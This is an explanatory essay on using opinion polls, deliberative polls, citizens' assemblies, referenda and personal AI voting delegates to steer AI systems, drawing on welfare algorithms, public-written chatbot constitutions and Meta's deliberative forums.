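# Can polls and referenda govern decisions made by AI?

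## What it means for public opinion to govern AI decisions

Public bodies use AI systems to deliver services, manage traffic and look for benefit fraud, and companies use them to screen job applicants and borrowers. The people affected seldom have a say in how these systems work. Democratic feedback is the general name for procedures that would give them a say by conveying the public's views to those who run an AI system, from opinion polls to binding votes. Some proposals would use surveys to adjust a system from week to week, while others would hold a referendum on whether the system should exist at all.

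AI decision-making includes both decisions a system makes itself and recommendations that an official normally follows. Whether a system fits this definition already matters in Britain. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most welfare benefits there, is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review. The department stresses that staff will make all the decisions, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved correct, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (race, sex, disability and so on). The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for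 fraud investigation", and it gave no figures for AI referrals.

The two statements are compatible. If staff normally review whichever claims the model picks, then choosing who has to go through a review is an AI decision, but deciding the award is not.

### One benefit, three kinds of decision

Suppose a country lets an AI system decide housing-benefit claims. A tenant applies online. The system reads the lease, payslips and bank records, then pays or refuses. An official can overrule it but rarely does.

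Suppose the system refuses a tenant who has just lost a job. Hardly anyone would want a poll on a single case like this, because whether the tenant qualifies should not depend on what the neighbours think of them. Public opinion should affect single cases only through the rule that the system applies to everybody.

The same country might use AI to make policy. Suppose the housing ministry has a model propose next year's rent ceilings for every district, and the cabinet adopts the draft with few changes. The right ceilings can't be looked up in any file, because higher ones help tenants in expensive cities and cost taxpayers elsewhere. People ordinarily settle such conflicts by voting, or by electing someone to decide.

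Humans also make decisions about the AI, such as whether it may refuse claims or only approve them, whether it may read bank records, and which company supplies it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) call public control over such decisions the democratisation of AI governance. They distinguish it from three other goals that are also called democratisation: wider access to AI tools, wider participation in building them and a wider spread of the profits. The distinction is useful because a society can achieve one of these goals without the others. A government could give every tenant a free AI assistant for filling in the form but no influence over the system that reads it. Seger and colleagues also point out that a public with real control might choose to restrict access to some AI.

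### What feedback could do

In the housing-benefit country, public opinion could be used to set the system's aims, authorise its use, monitor it, and take decisions back from it.

Aims come in because every benefit system makes two sorts of mistake: it pays people who do not qualify, and it refuses people who do. Say the AI system estimates, for each claim, the probability *p* that the tenant does not qualify. Let *W* stand for the harm of a wrongful payment and *R* for the harm of a wrongful refusal. Paying the claim then carries an expected harm of *pW*, and refusing it an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusal does less expected harm only when

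*p* > *R* / (*R* + *W*).

If refusing a valid claim is as bad as paying an invalid one, the system should refuse any claim that is more likely than not to be invalid. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad, perhaps because it can end in eviction, the system should refuse only when *p*, the probability that the claim is invalid, is above 90 per cent. Better data will improve the estimate of *p*, but it can't settle how bad an eviction is compared with a wasted payment. A survey or an assembly could supply that judgement.

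Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, put the general idea in the terms of social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. They treat the AI system as a function *f*. It takes an input *X*, such as the tenant's file, together with the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of the people with a stake in the matter, and returns an outcome *Y*:

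*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*.

Many present systems don't take people's preferences as an input, so the formula shrinks to *f*(*X*) = *Y*. Such a system passes one basic test of fairness, that nobody's preferences count for more than anybody else's, because it ignores everyone's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues therefore look for stronger requirements, under which people's input has a real effect on the outcome. In the housing-benefit case, the preferences would have to concern the general rule, such as the size of *R* relative to *W*, and never a named tenant.

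Authorisation can be a simple yes or no before anyone builds the system. Bachmann and colleagues focus on a conditional version, in which the public sets standards at the start and the system goes live only if it meets them. For numerical standards, they suggest procedures based on the median. If five citizens would tolerate wrongful refusals in 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 per cent of cases, the median is 3, and the strictest citizen could not lower it by claiming to tolerate none. Because organisations often put existing systems to new uses, they also want a separate authorisation for each use, so that permission to assess housing benefit, for example, would not cover disability benefit.

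A British algorithm shows why permission at the start is not enough. It selected housing-benefit claims for review, and in the pilot two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong amount. After three years of ordinary use the figure was one in three, and the fruitless reviews had cost about £4.4 million, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch is a campaign group, but the data came from the Department for Work and Pensions. Whether one in three is good enough is again a question of values, but nobody could put it to the public until somebody had obtained the figure. An opinion poll would have been a poor substitute for that figure, because most people in a national sample do not claim housing benefit and have no experience of the algorithm to report. Bachmann and colleagues leave monitoring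 outside their framework, as a matter for governance on a larger scale.

Taking decisions back means ending or narrowing the AI system's authority so that humans make the decisions again. Narrowing is often more practical. For example, the AI system might keep approving claims while officials take over all the refusals. The country could also set a trigger for this in advance, such as two bad poll results in a row among claimants. The closest existing procedure is the abrogative referendum, in which citizens can repeal all or part of a law. *Direct Democracy* (2008), a guide from the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, lists it only in Italy and a few Latin American countries. If a statute there gave the AI system its powers, voters could in principle repeal that clause.

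### The instruments

The most familiar tool is the poll, which surveys a sample of people without first briefing them or having them discuss the issue. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* calls such answers "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines" and attributes them to rational ignorance, meaning that people have little reason to study the trade-offs because one person's opinion hardly ever changes a policy.

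James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to get round this. Researchers poll a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. Small groups with trained moderators discuss the issue and work out questions for competing experts and politicians. The researchers then ask the original questions again. Stanford University reports that at a South Korean event in August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent. An ordinary poll and a deliberative poll can therefore yield opposite majorities on the same question, and people disagree about which majority should count.

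A citizens' assembly also draws its members at random, but they work for much longer, hearing evidence and weighing the options before they vote on written recommendations. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a study for the OECD, Česnulaitytė found that the average assembly had 90 members and the average deliberative poll 226. A deliberative poll would show what share of briefed citizens would let an AI system refuse housing benefit claims, while an assembly could write the conditions under which the system may do so.

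The other instruments are votes. In a referendum, the whole electorate votes on a single question, usually because the government or the law requires it. In a citizens' initiative, citizens draft the proposal and force a vote by collecting enough signatures. A recall uses a similar process to end the term of an elected representative or official early.

These instruments differ on two scales. The authorities must by law carry out a binding result but may ignore an advisory one. Some results also come quickly, while others follow long consideration. The averages in the table are from Česnulaitytė, and the entries on votes follow International IDEA.

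| Instrument | Binding or advisory | Quick or considered |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Advisory | Quick, with no briefing or discussion |
| Deliberative poll | Advisory | Fairly considered: 1.6 days of meetings |
| Citizens' assembly | Advisory, unless the authority commits itself to act | Considered: 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks |
| Referendum | Either, depending on the law | Slow, with a campaign; study is up to each voter |
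| Citizens' initiative | Either, depending on the law | Slow: often months for signatures, then a campaign |
| Recall | Always binding | Slow: signatures first, then a vote |

International IDEA notes that a democratic government may find it hard to disregard even an advisory referendum, as the Dutch government did after the 2005 vote on the European constitutional treaty. Governments also do not always treat a binding result as final. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001, and each government held a second vote a year later on a slightly different question. An advisory body can also lead to a vote of the whole people, as when the Irish government followed the recommendation of the 2016 to 2018 citizens' assembly and called a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause.

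The value of an advisory result depends largely on what the authority has promised to do with it. In the conclusion to *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Chwalisz recommends that authorities commit publicly to responding to recommendations or acting on them. A minister could meet that commitment by publishing reasons for doing nothing. The Democracy Levels framework grades participation in AI by how much control it hands over. Chwalisz also found that the vast majority of the 289 deliberative processes in the study were one-off events. A one-off event may be enough to authorise a benefit system, but it is a weak way to monitor one that engineers keep updating, because the assembly will have disbanded long before later versions are released.

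A slow process does not guarantee considered votes, since a referendum can follow months of campaigning and still collect votes from people who gave the matter five minutes. Delay also does harm when a faulty system refuses claims every day, and in many countries citizens cannot start a referendum at all. International IDEA counted 37 countries with some form of initiative in 2008, and found that almost no proposal gets through where the law demands signatures from more than 15 per cent of registered voters. Recall has a further limitation for AI because it only removes a person. Voters might use it against the official who bought the system, but the system would keep running.

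### Delegation and legitimacy

Delegation means handing a decision to someone or something else while keeping the right to take it back. Modern government is a long chain of it. Voters elect representatives, who pass a housing-benefit law and leave officials to apply it. In the imagined country the officials have passed the claims on again, to a machine. At each link someone gives up day-to-day control and keeps a means of recovering it: voters have the next election, ministers can instruct officials, and officials can overrule the system or switch it off. (Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies such arrangements.)

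Democratic feedback, such as a poll or referendum on the benefit system, connects voters directly to the AI, bypassing the politicians and officials in between. One can see this as repairing a chain of delegation that has grown too long, or as avoiding the only people in that chain whose job is to answer for the result.

Political scientists, building on Fritz Scharpf's work on the European Union, identify three sources of legitimacy that could give the refused tenant reason to accept the decision. Input legitimacy comes from having had a say, for example because the tenant voted or people like the tenant sat on the assembly that set the threshold. Process legitimacy, often called throughput legitimacy, comes from fair procedure, such as a letter giving reasons and an appeal to a human being. Output legitimacy comes from good results, such as paying the right people the right amount within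 days. A country can have one without the others. Voters might approve a system that makes many mistakes, or a government might introduce a very accurate one without consulting them.

Legitimacy in this sense means that people accept a decision, and surveys can measure whether they do. People sometimes reject a fair and accurate system or are content with a bad one, so whether a decision deserves acceptance is a separate question. The hardest test of legitimacy is losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the decision as fair.

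### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views on how much weight public opinion should have. One is that frequent surveys should steer AI systems more or less continuously, with help from AI delegates, which are personal systems that predict or cast their owners' votes on policy. Advocates of deliberation hold that opinions should count only after people have seen evidence and had time to consider and discuss it. Supporters of binding referenda hold that an AI system should gain or lose power over the public only through a vote of the whole electorate that the government must carry out. Sceptics would leave these decisions to elected representatives, courts and experts, because majorities can be badly informed or unjust to the people a system affects most.

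Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether people accept decisions made by AI, and whether they accept them more readily when they have had a say. If a good result or a fair appeal is enough for them, the sceptics have less to worry about. The second is whether officials and AI companies act on public opinion when the law does not force them to. If they mostly ignore it, surveys have little influence and the case for binding votes is stronger. The third is whether polls and votes measure what the public wants. The more the answers depend on wording or passing mood, the stronger the case for deliberation, or for not counting opinions at all. The fourth is whether the public could decide when control returns to humans, and do so soon enough to help the tenants whom the system is wrongly refusing.

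## The case for steering AI with surveys and personal AI delegates

In the housing-benefit country, voters can judge the AI system once every four or five years, in an election that also decides taxes, schools and defence. Engineers may change the system dozens of times in between. Advocates of continuous input see this arrangement as left over from a time when asking people anything was expensive. Pollsters can now ask thousands of people about a single rule within days, and an AI interviewer can question tens of thousands in a week.

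### One rule at a time

Bundling issues can do worse than blur what voters want. Suppose the country has five voters and two parties, and the election turns on three questions about the benefit system. Party X answers yes to all three, and party Y answers no to all three. Each voter backs the party that agrees with them on more of the questions.

| Voter | May the AI refuse claims? | May it read bank records? | May a private company run it? | Votes for |
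|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | X |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | X |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | X |
| 4 | No | No | No | Y |
| 5 | No | No | No | Y |

Party X wins by three votes to two, although on each of the three questions, three of the five voters reject its position. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A survey that asked the questions separately would have shown all three majorities against the party's positions.

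However, majorities on different questions can conflict. People may want faster payments, fewer mistakes and a smaller budget, and a political party at least has to try to reconcile these demands. Surveys can do this only by asking about the trade-off itself, for example how many wrongful payments people would accept to prevent one wrongful eviction.

The case doesn't depend on surveys being better than elections. Most of the rules an AI system follows never come up at an election at all, because staff at the company or ministry that built it choose them. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. A survey has to improve on the guesses of those companies' staff, which is a lower bar. (Independent experts had the trust of 43 per cent,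 a figure that suits the sceptics better than the advocates of surveys.)

The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan has called the goal "society-in-the-loop". A human in the loop is an operator who checks a machine's individual decisions, like an official who can reverse the refusal of a claim. With society in the loop, the people the system affects also decide which trade-offs it should make and check that it follows those decisions.

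### Writing a chatbot's rules

In 2023, members of the public wrote the rules for a chatbot at the invitation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on technology. The two organisations built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a list of written principles, called a constitution. The model produces two responses to a prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes similar responses more likely. People can therefore change the model's behaviour by changing the principles, without labelling thousands of examples by hand.

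For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

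The researchers could have taken the most popular statements. Instead they used software to sort the participants, by their voting patterns, into two opinion groups, one about twice the size of the other. They then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

consensus(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about three-quarters of all participants favour it, but it scores only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, and since neither probability can exceed 1, every statement that passed had the estimated support of at least 72 per cent of each group. This cut-off yielded 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution, which made the two easier to compare. It was not based on any theory of how much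 agreement a rule needs.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, because principles chosen by most participants govern the model for everybody. The consensus score softens this only for minorities that are large enough, and vote distinctively enough, to form their own group. Wheelchair users in a sample of a thousand would not form one. Participants did endorse a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities, but the procedure didn't require them to.

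After merging similar statements, the researchers turned each one into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public's emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and its principles more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

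| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

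Elo scores summarise how often raters preferred one model's responses to another's. On the usual scale, a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model's response in about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call that difference only just statistically significant. (Their table labels the row "harmfulness", but their discussion treats a higher score as better.) The clearest gain is the fall in bias, which was comparatively large for disability, in line with the principle on accessibility.

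On one test, the public's model gave answers to opinion-poll questions that were slightly less like Americans' answers than the standard model's were. The difference was 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to take a side more often, which fits its principles on impartiality. People who write rules for an AI do not necessarily want it to share their opinions. If a company had polled the same Americans on abortion or taxes and trained a model to imitate their answers, it would have missed the impartiality they asked for.

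The experiment shows that public input can be used to train a working model with little or no loss of measured ability. It is weaker evidence that the model obeys the public. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether it followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow any specific principle. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is a serious gap for a benefit system. "Pay people who qualify" and "do not waste public money" would probably both pass the consensus test easily, but they don't establish how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment. Consensus was common partly because so many of the statements were this easy to agree with. On the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 75 percentage points.

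### Consultation by the companies

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to experiment with ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 each and required every team to involve at least 500 people and publish its results about three months after selection. The suggested questions included when an assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice and how it should handle the views of public figures. OpenAI limited the questions to model behaviour because researchers can test an answer by changing the model and comparing its behaviour. The results were not binding, "at least for now".

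OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the ten funded teams saw public opinion change often, sometimes from one day to the next. Advocates of continuous input can argue that people should therefore be asked repeatedly, since a single consultation would turn one day's opinion into a lasting rule. But such frequent change is also a reason to doubt that any one day's answer should steer the system. In sessions run by one team, Collective Dialogues, an average of 85 per cent of participants supported a clause saying that the policy should be updated regularly as AI develops.

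The same team produced guidelines for American voters to judge, and each one, including those on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. But a few people in each session thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and a majority vote overrode them. Another team, Inclusive.AI, let people spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt. It found that people saw methods of this kind as fairer and more democratic, as long as everyone had an equal say.

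OpenAI later ran its own consultation on the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, and none had to read the document. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI adopted some of them.

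Ranking examples avoids the vagueness of a principle like "be unbiased", but somebody then has to guess the rule behind the rankings. OpenAI did not ask the participants afterwards whether the amendments expressed what they had meant. Participants also had not weighed one principle against another. Someone who ranked a permissive answer about erotica first, for instance, had not considered children's safety. Even the 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one AI model's reading of the Model Spec, and another model might have read it differently.

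Anthropic has done this at the largest scale. For one week in December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains that the interviewer asked everyone the same core questions and then followed up on the answers. Many people began by saying they wanted help with e-mail or other routine work, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about spending more time with their families. A multiple-choice poll would probably have counted them as wanting productivity. Anthropic used AI classifiers to sort the transcripts. In the results, 19 per cent of people mainly wanted to do better work, 27 per cent worried that AI was unreliable, about 22 per cent worried about jobs, and a similar share worried about the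 loss of human autonomy.

All of these people already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Leaving out non-users matters, because in Anthropic's survey of the general public, 54 per cent of those who use AI at work every day were worried about job losses, against 70 per cent of those who never do. A benefit agency would make the same mistake on a larger scale if it consulted only the officials who use its software and not the tenants who are harmed by its errors. The interviews also asked about hopes and fears in general and didn't ask anyone to decide on a rule. But they do answer one old objection to continuous input, that nobody could hold a conversation with so many people.

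### A delegate for every voter

Surveys and interviews still take up people's time, and a country with hundreds of rules to settle each year would exhaust its respondents before it had asked about them all. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each bill and votes on it as the citizen would. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could vote themselves on anything that mattered to them. César Hidalgo proposed a similar idea in 2018 called augmented democracy, in which software agents let people take part more often and on narrower questions than they could manage alone.

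The proposal depends on whether an agent can predict how its owner would vote. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies drawn at random from a list of 67, all taken from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. One pair, for example, set investment in clean energy against a bigger programme of subsidised pharmacies. The list allows 2,211 different pairs, but the volunteers made only 8,719 choices in all, or about 33 each, so a delegate would have to predict nearly all of its owner's choices.

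The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were right about 70 per cent.

A fairer comparison is with the "bundle rule", which mirrors what parties already do by assuming that a left-wing voter always picks the policy from Lula's programme and a conservative always picks the one from Bolsonaro's. The language models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose a policy of Lula's, for instance, every model predicted it at least 80 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the bundle rule. The models also predicted between 65 and 77 per cent of choices between two policies of the same candidate, where party loyalty gives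 no guidance. This is the study's best evidence for unbundling, because it shows that people have predictable preferences that their choice of candidate does not reveal.

These were not yet personal delegates in Lavi's sense, because the models were given only facts such as age, sex, education, place and political leaning for the volunteers in the test half. Two neighbours with the same profile would have received the same predicted votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for shareholders, cites research in which language models predicted individuals' survey answers more accurately, and with less bias, when given more personal information. The six models are also old by the standards of 2026, so newer ones might exceed 77 per cent.

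Gudiño and colleagues then turned from individuals to the group. They gave each policy a win rate:

win rate = times people chose the policy ÷ times it appeared in a pair.

Win rates in a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in win rates among all 267 (an *R*² of 0.30). When a language model trained on those 13 or so predicted the choices of some of the others, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. With a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points, and the researchers claim an advantage only for samples below about 30 per cent. The "population" here was the 267 volunteers, who leaned left, so the result is not direct evidence about Brazil.

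A model that misjudges one choice in four can still estimate the whole group well, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose 52 per cent of voters want to let the AI refuse housing-benefit claims, and the delegates are right about 77 per cent of supporters and the same share of opponents. They will cast 51 per cent of their votes in favour (0.52 × 0.77 + 0.48 × 0.23), and the majority will still win. But if they are right about 70 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents, they will cast only 46 per cent in favour, and the majority will lose, although the delegates are nearly as accurate on average.

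Errors may be uneven across groups. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Where people without degrees tend to favour one side, that side will lose votes in the count. To check for such errors, *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) sets out a test that compares the votes a language model generates with the votes people report, both for each person and in total for each racial or other group. Gudiño and colleagues also found that some predictions changed when the two policies swapped places, and concluded that language models were not ready for a full system. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, adds that attackers could manipulate the agents with specially written text.

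Lavi expects the technical faults to be fixed and worries more about the problems that would remain. People can be irresponsible in their opinions when holding them has no consequences, so a constitution would still have to make some principles hard for the delegates' votes to change. Delegates would also hold a detailed record of each citizen's politics. Lavi answers that people have grown used to giving up privacy and would have less to fear once power was widely shared. This is a poor answer for tenants who depend on the government for their rent and may have good reason to keep their votes secret from it. Lavi takes most seriously the objection that the leaders who would have to build the system would lose power by it. Lavi replies with a version of Pascal's wager, that a system nobody develops will certainly never be used, which may justify research but gives no reason to expect adoption.

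### Multivac

Thirteen people stood in for 267 in the Brazilian test. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), one person stands in for the whole electorate. A supercomputer called Multivac, which has absorbed everything humanity has produced, interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the story to ask why anyone who thinks the purpose of democracy is to give people what they want should keep the ballot if an AI system could infer the whole population's wishes in fine detail. A ballot records one choice out of a few, doesn't show how much the voter cares and leaves out everyone who stays at home.

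Perfect knowledge of everybody's wishes would not settle what the group wants. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters that fits the benefit system well. Four voters would most like the AI to decide all claims, then to only approve them, and would least like to have no AI. Two rank approvals only first, no AI second and full automation last. One ranks no AI first, approvals only second and full automation last. If each voter names a favourite, full automation wins with four votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, approvals only wins by nine points to eight. Someone who believes in majority rule will say four out of seven is enough, while someone who cares about losers' consent will notice that the other three all put full automation last. Multivac would have to choose between these methods, and knowing what the voters think would not determine which one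 it should use.

Revel and Pénigaud's main reply draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a democratic state needs "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share". People can all see that nobody's ballot counts twice under one person, one vote, but they couldn't check that Multivac gave the unemployed tenant's wishes the same weight as the landlord's.

Accuracy alone would not make up for this. Even if Multivac always did what most people wanted, they would have no way to make it change course if it later began to err or its owners altered it. Each voter has very little power in an election, but together voters can dismiss a government without first persuading it that it is wrong.

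People would also find it harder to contest a decision. A minister who refuses to change the rules for housing benefit has to defend them and can lose office over them. A language model can produce plausible reasons for almost anything and, as Revel and Pénigaud point out, bears no responsibility for its choices. Worse, if a system is supposed to embody the people's will, its opponents have no standing to object, because they are among the people whose will it has supposedly carried out. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI summaries of public opinion should inform debate but never be binding.

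The reply is decisive against a single machine that rules by inference. It has less force against Lavi's delegates, because each person keeps one vote, anyone can add up the votes, and owners can check and overrule their own agents. It is uncertain whether owners would do so. A delegate saves effort only to the extent that its owner leaves it alone, and an owner who never checks it has little more control than a citizen under Multivac. A sensible design would have the delegate vote when it is confident and ask its owner otherwise. Some evidence suggests this could work. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* cites a 2023 study in which language models that had seen a person's earlier votes on policy statements predicted the next ones accurately, and were right about as often as their stated confidence implied.

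## The case for deliberation before opinions are counted

An AI delegate learns from opinions its owner already holds. That may work for questions about rents and evictions, which most people know something about. But few people have considered how often a chatbot should remind them that it is a machine, so even a delegate that predicts their answer perfectly predicts only a first reaction. On unfamiliar questions like this, advocates of deliberation would let AI systems follow only the opinions people hold after briefing and discussion.

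James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, calls the opinions people form after deliberating the public's "considered judgments" in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Because the participants are a random sample, their opinions estimate what the whole public would think if everyone had the same chance to deliberate. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) would leave most choices about using AI to individual users, except where a choice affects other people or where what people choose differs greatly from what they would prefer on reflection. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, is more concerned with who has a right to be heard. She writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, "More people, not fewer, need a say before consequential decisions are made."

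### A weekend with 1,545 people

Meta, which owns Facebook, has organised the largest tests of this idea on AI. These Community Forums are deliberative polls run with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. The October 2023 forum was about the principles that should guide how a chatbot interacts with its users.

For the forum described in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and found 5,476 who were interested in an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group to answer the surveys without any discussion. Of those invited, 1,545 took part in the discussion.

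An advisory committee had vetted the briefing material, which gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Participants met by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who stayed silent and moved the group from one proposal to the next. Participants then questioned experts and took a second survey, as in any deliberative poll. An observer from Democracy Technologies heard one participant say that relationships with chatbots were a creepy idea but might do less harm than prostitution.

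Some opinions changed enough that a company relying on the first survey would have adopted a different rule from one relying on the second. Before the weekend, the Americans' favourite rule on disclosure, chosen by 34 per cent, was that a chatbot should tell users it is a bot every time it responds. Afterwards only 19 per cent chose it, making it their third choice, and the favourite was a single notice when the user registers, with 39 per cent.

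People also change their answers for other reasons, such as reading the news or seeing the questions a second time. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. If *P* is the participants' average rating of a proposal and *C* is the control group's, then

effect of the forum = (*P* after − *P* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

One proposal would have let chatbots use past conversations to improve the service without telling the user. American participants' average rating of it fell by 0.97 points. Nearly two-fifths of that fall would probably have happened without the forum, and subtracting that part leaves a fall of about 0.6 points.

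Chang and colleagues report 36 such comparisons for each country, or 144 in all. Thirty were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. So deliberation did change opinions, but on most questions the change was too small to detect. The Stanford team replies that an unchanged opinion is also valuable, because people kept it after hearing the opposing arguments. This is fair, but it also means that Meta could have learned much of the same from the first survey alone, at far lower cost. Deliberation is most useful on questions where opinions are unsettled, and nobody can be sure beforehand which questions those are.

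The control group is also an imperfect comparison. Only 39 per cent of the people invited attended, whereas 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey. People who choose to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more willing than others to change their minds.

### From virtual reality to AI agents

Meta's first forum, in December 2022, was much larger, with 6,488 participants in 32 countries by Meta's count. They discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality, particularly in members-only spaces, where protecting people can conflict with their privacy. According to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, support for giving platform owners access to video from these spaces rose from 59 to 71 per cent. At the end, 78 per cent wanted to require creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a moderation course,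 but only 43 per cent wanted to remove the spaces. These percentages describe only the participants, and the 2023 results suggest that some of the change would have happened anyway.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes an October 2024 forum of about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Participants supported AI agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what happens to those conversations.

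In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret whatever the wearer sees. Opposition to letting the glasses decide when to record rose from 55 per cent before the discussion to 73 per cent after it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also asked who should make the rules. The table gives the share who supported each answer after deliberation, and people could support more than one.

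| Who should decide how people use AI glasses? | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 68% | 49% | 84% |
| The workplace or school | Not asked | 80% | Not asked |
| Governments | 39% | 36% | 15% |
| Companies | 24% | 34% | 15% |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 24% | 17% | 45% |

Very few participants wanted the AI assistant to decide anywhere. They were also wary of governments, which counts against the expectation that deliberation produces demands for public regulation. Support for workplaces and schools rose most, from 63 to 80 per cent, after participants had discussed cheating and data security.

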